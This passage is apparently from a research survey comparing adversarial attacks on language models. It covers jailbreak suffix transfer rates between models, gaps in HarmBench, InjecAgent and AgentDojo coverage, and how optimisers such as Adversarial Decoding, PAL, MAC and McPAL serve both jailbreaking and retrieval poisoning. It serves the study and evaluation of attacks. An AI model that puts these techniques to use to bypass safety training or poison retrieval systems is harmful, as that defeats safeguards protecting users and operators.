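How well an attack transfers between two models also depends on the direction. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes built on Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen2.5, which is easier to jailbreak, than suffixes built on Qwen2.5 did on Llama 3.2. Wu and colleagues found a similar asymmetry with ECHO. They saved the 25 best texts for each of 520 requests and tried them on other models without further search. The table gives the share of requests for which the saved texts succeeded, for three of their five models.

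| Built on | Tested on Llama 2 | Tested on Qwen2.5 | Tested on Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | – | 54.6% | 55.4% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 28.5% | – | 63.9% |
| Gemma 3 (12 billion) | 33.3% | 65.0% | – |

ECHO succeeded on 75–89% of requests on the models where it ran its search. Its success rate was considerably lower, though still substantial, when the attacks were transferred to other open models. Transfer to GPT-5.4, a commercial model, succeeded on only 10.0%, even with 25 texts per request. Commercial services add separate safety classifiers, so it isn't clear how much of the drop is due to the model itself. Either way, results from five small open models are weak evidence that an attack works on language models in general.

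### What the public benchmarks leave out

A shared benchmark that covered every kind of attack would be a natural place to test claims of generality. To check whether existing benchmarks are that broad, Iyer and colleagues read the documentation of three main ones and marked which cells each one tests in a matrix of four targets and six defence layers that they had developed.

| Benchmark | Cells tested |
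|---|---|
| HarmBench | Safety bypass by persuasion and obfuscation, and partly by instructional and cross-modal attacks |
| InjecAgent | System hijacking and information exfiltration, both by indirect injection |
| AgentDojo | The same two as InjecAgent |

Together, the benchmarks cover at most six of the 24 cells, or four if partially covered cells are excluded. Three more jailbreak benchmarks covered no additional cells. None of the benchmarks tests service disruption or attacks on model internals.

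In Iyer and colleagues' table, InjecAgent and AgentDojo test the same two cells, although the paper says that the three main benchmarks have no cells in common. HarmBench shares no cells with the other two, so a good score on HarmBench is no evidence about prompt injection against agents, and a good score on AgentDojo is no evidence about jailbreaks.

The benchmarks cover only six of the 24 cells, but those six contain about 80% of the leaves in Iyer and colleagues' taxonomy, because benchmarks and researchers concentrate on the same attacks. Iyer and colleagues reject counting leaves because it reflects how much attention attacks receive rather than how important they are. That is fair, but counting cells assumes that all cells matter equally, and five of the 24 contain no attacks in the taxonomy. The benchmarks cover one of those five, information exfiltration by indirect injection.

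The audit leaves out attacks on training. Even within its scope, these benchmarks have not shown, and could not have shown, that any attack is general across the matrix.

Instructional attacks are another candidate, since they appear in all four rows of the matrix. Iyer and colleagues also call instruction manipulation the most versatile technique. But the label covers 110 different kinds of attack, so its appearance in every row doesn't show that any one kind works in all of them.

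### Does generality belong to the attack or to its parts?

Adversarial Decoding looks like one attack with several uses. Comparing two of those uses shows how much changes between them:

| Part | Retrieval poisoning | Jailbreaking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | Beam search | Beam search |
| Readability score | Yes | Yes |
| Other score | Similarity to the target queries | Probability of a compliant opening |
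| Fixed text written by a person | A sentence that steers the answer | A short layout around the request |
| Access to the target | Embeddings | Token probabilities |

Only the search and the readability score stay the same. The hand-written parts also matter, as layout did in Ben-Tov and Sharif's experiments, so a new objective can take more work than "adding a scorer" implies.

The part that carries over isn't unique to this attack. Ben-Tov and Sharif's library implements BEAST and Adversarial Decoding as two configurations of one beam-search optimiser. The main difference is that Adversarial Decoding gets its candidate tokens from a separate language model.

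Ben-Tov and Sharif also built a new optimiser, McPAL, from two existing ones, using a few lines of code to add MAC's averaged gradient to PAL's way of sampling candidates. McPAL had the best average rank on both jailbreaks and retrieval poisoning, although its lead over PAL and MAC was too small to rule out chance. McPAL would be the most general attack if that meant having the best average rank on these two tasks.

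The access an attack needs also depends on the combination of optimiser and objective. Random search can work from embeddings alone when the objective is retrieval, but it needs token probabilities for the usual jailbreak objective.

The way an attack's parts are combined matters as well as the parts themselves. Wu and colleagues tested ECHO's parts on 100 requests to Llama 2. Replacing its score for harmful answers with the usual score for a compliant opening, while keeping its search, reduced success from 59% to 8%. Keeping the original score but using a greedy search reduced success to 21%, so neither part alone accounts for the result. By contrast, Ben-Tov and Sharif found no consistent gain from the four losses they tried with MAC on single instructions. A part that makes a large difference in one attack may make little in another, so each new combination needs to be tested.

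Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that attacks adapted to a particular defence succeed far more often than fixed ones. An attack that succeeds against many defences is therefore probably a procedure that someone can adapt to each defence, rather than a fixed text.

Each kind of generality therefore belongs to a different part of an attack. An optimiser can work with many objectives. A text can work for many requests or transfer to many models, though how far depends partly on the requests and models. The optimiser and objective together determine what access the attack needs. A named attack combines these parts, and its success rates apply to that combination under the conditions tested.

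The evidence doesn't support calling any named attack the most general. It does support two narrower claims:

Of the ten methods in Zhang and colleagues' table, Adversarial Decoding is the only one shown to produce mostly readable text for both retrieval poisoning and jailbreaks. Using token probabilities, it jailbroke three open models from 2023 and 2024 on 66.5–73.5% of 200 requests. Its retrieval documents ranked in the top five for 19.5–46% of queries, depending on the encoder they were written for. Other methods had higher success rates on some of these models and encoders.

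In a comparison of 14 optimisers that search over tokens, all with the same objective and compute limit, PAL and MAC ranked at or near the top for both jailbreaks and retrieval poisoning. The tests covered four open language models and four open embedding models.

To extend the first claim to "the most general", researchers would have to run Adversarial Decoding and competing methods on the same objectives, models and defences, with equal budgets and with each method tuned for each task. They would also have to decide how much each of the five strengths counts.
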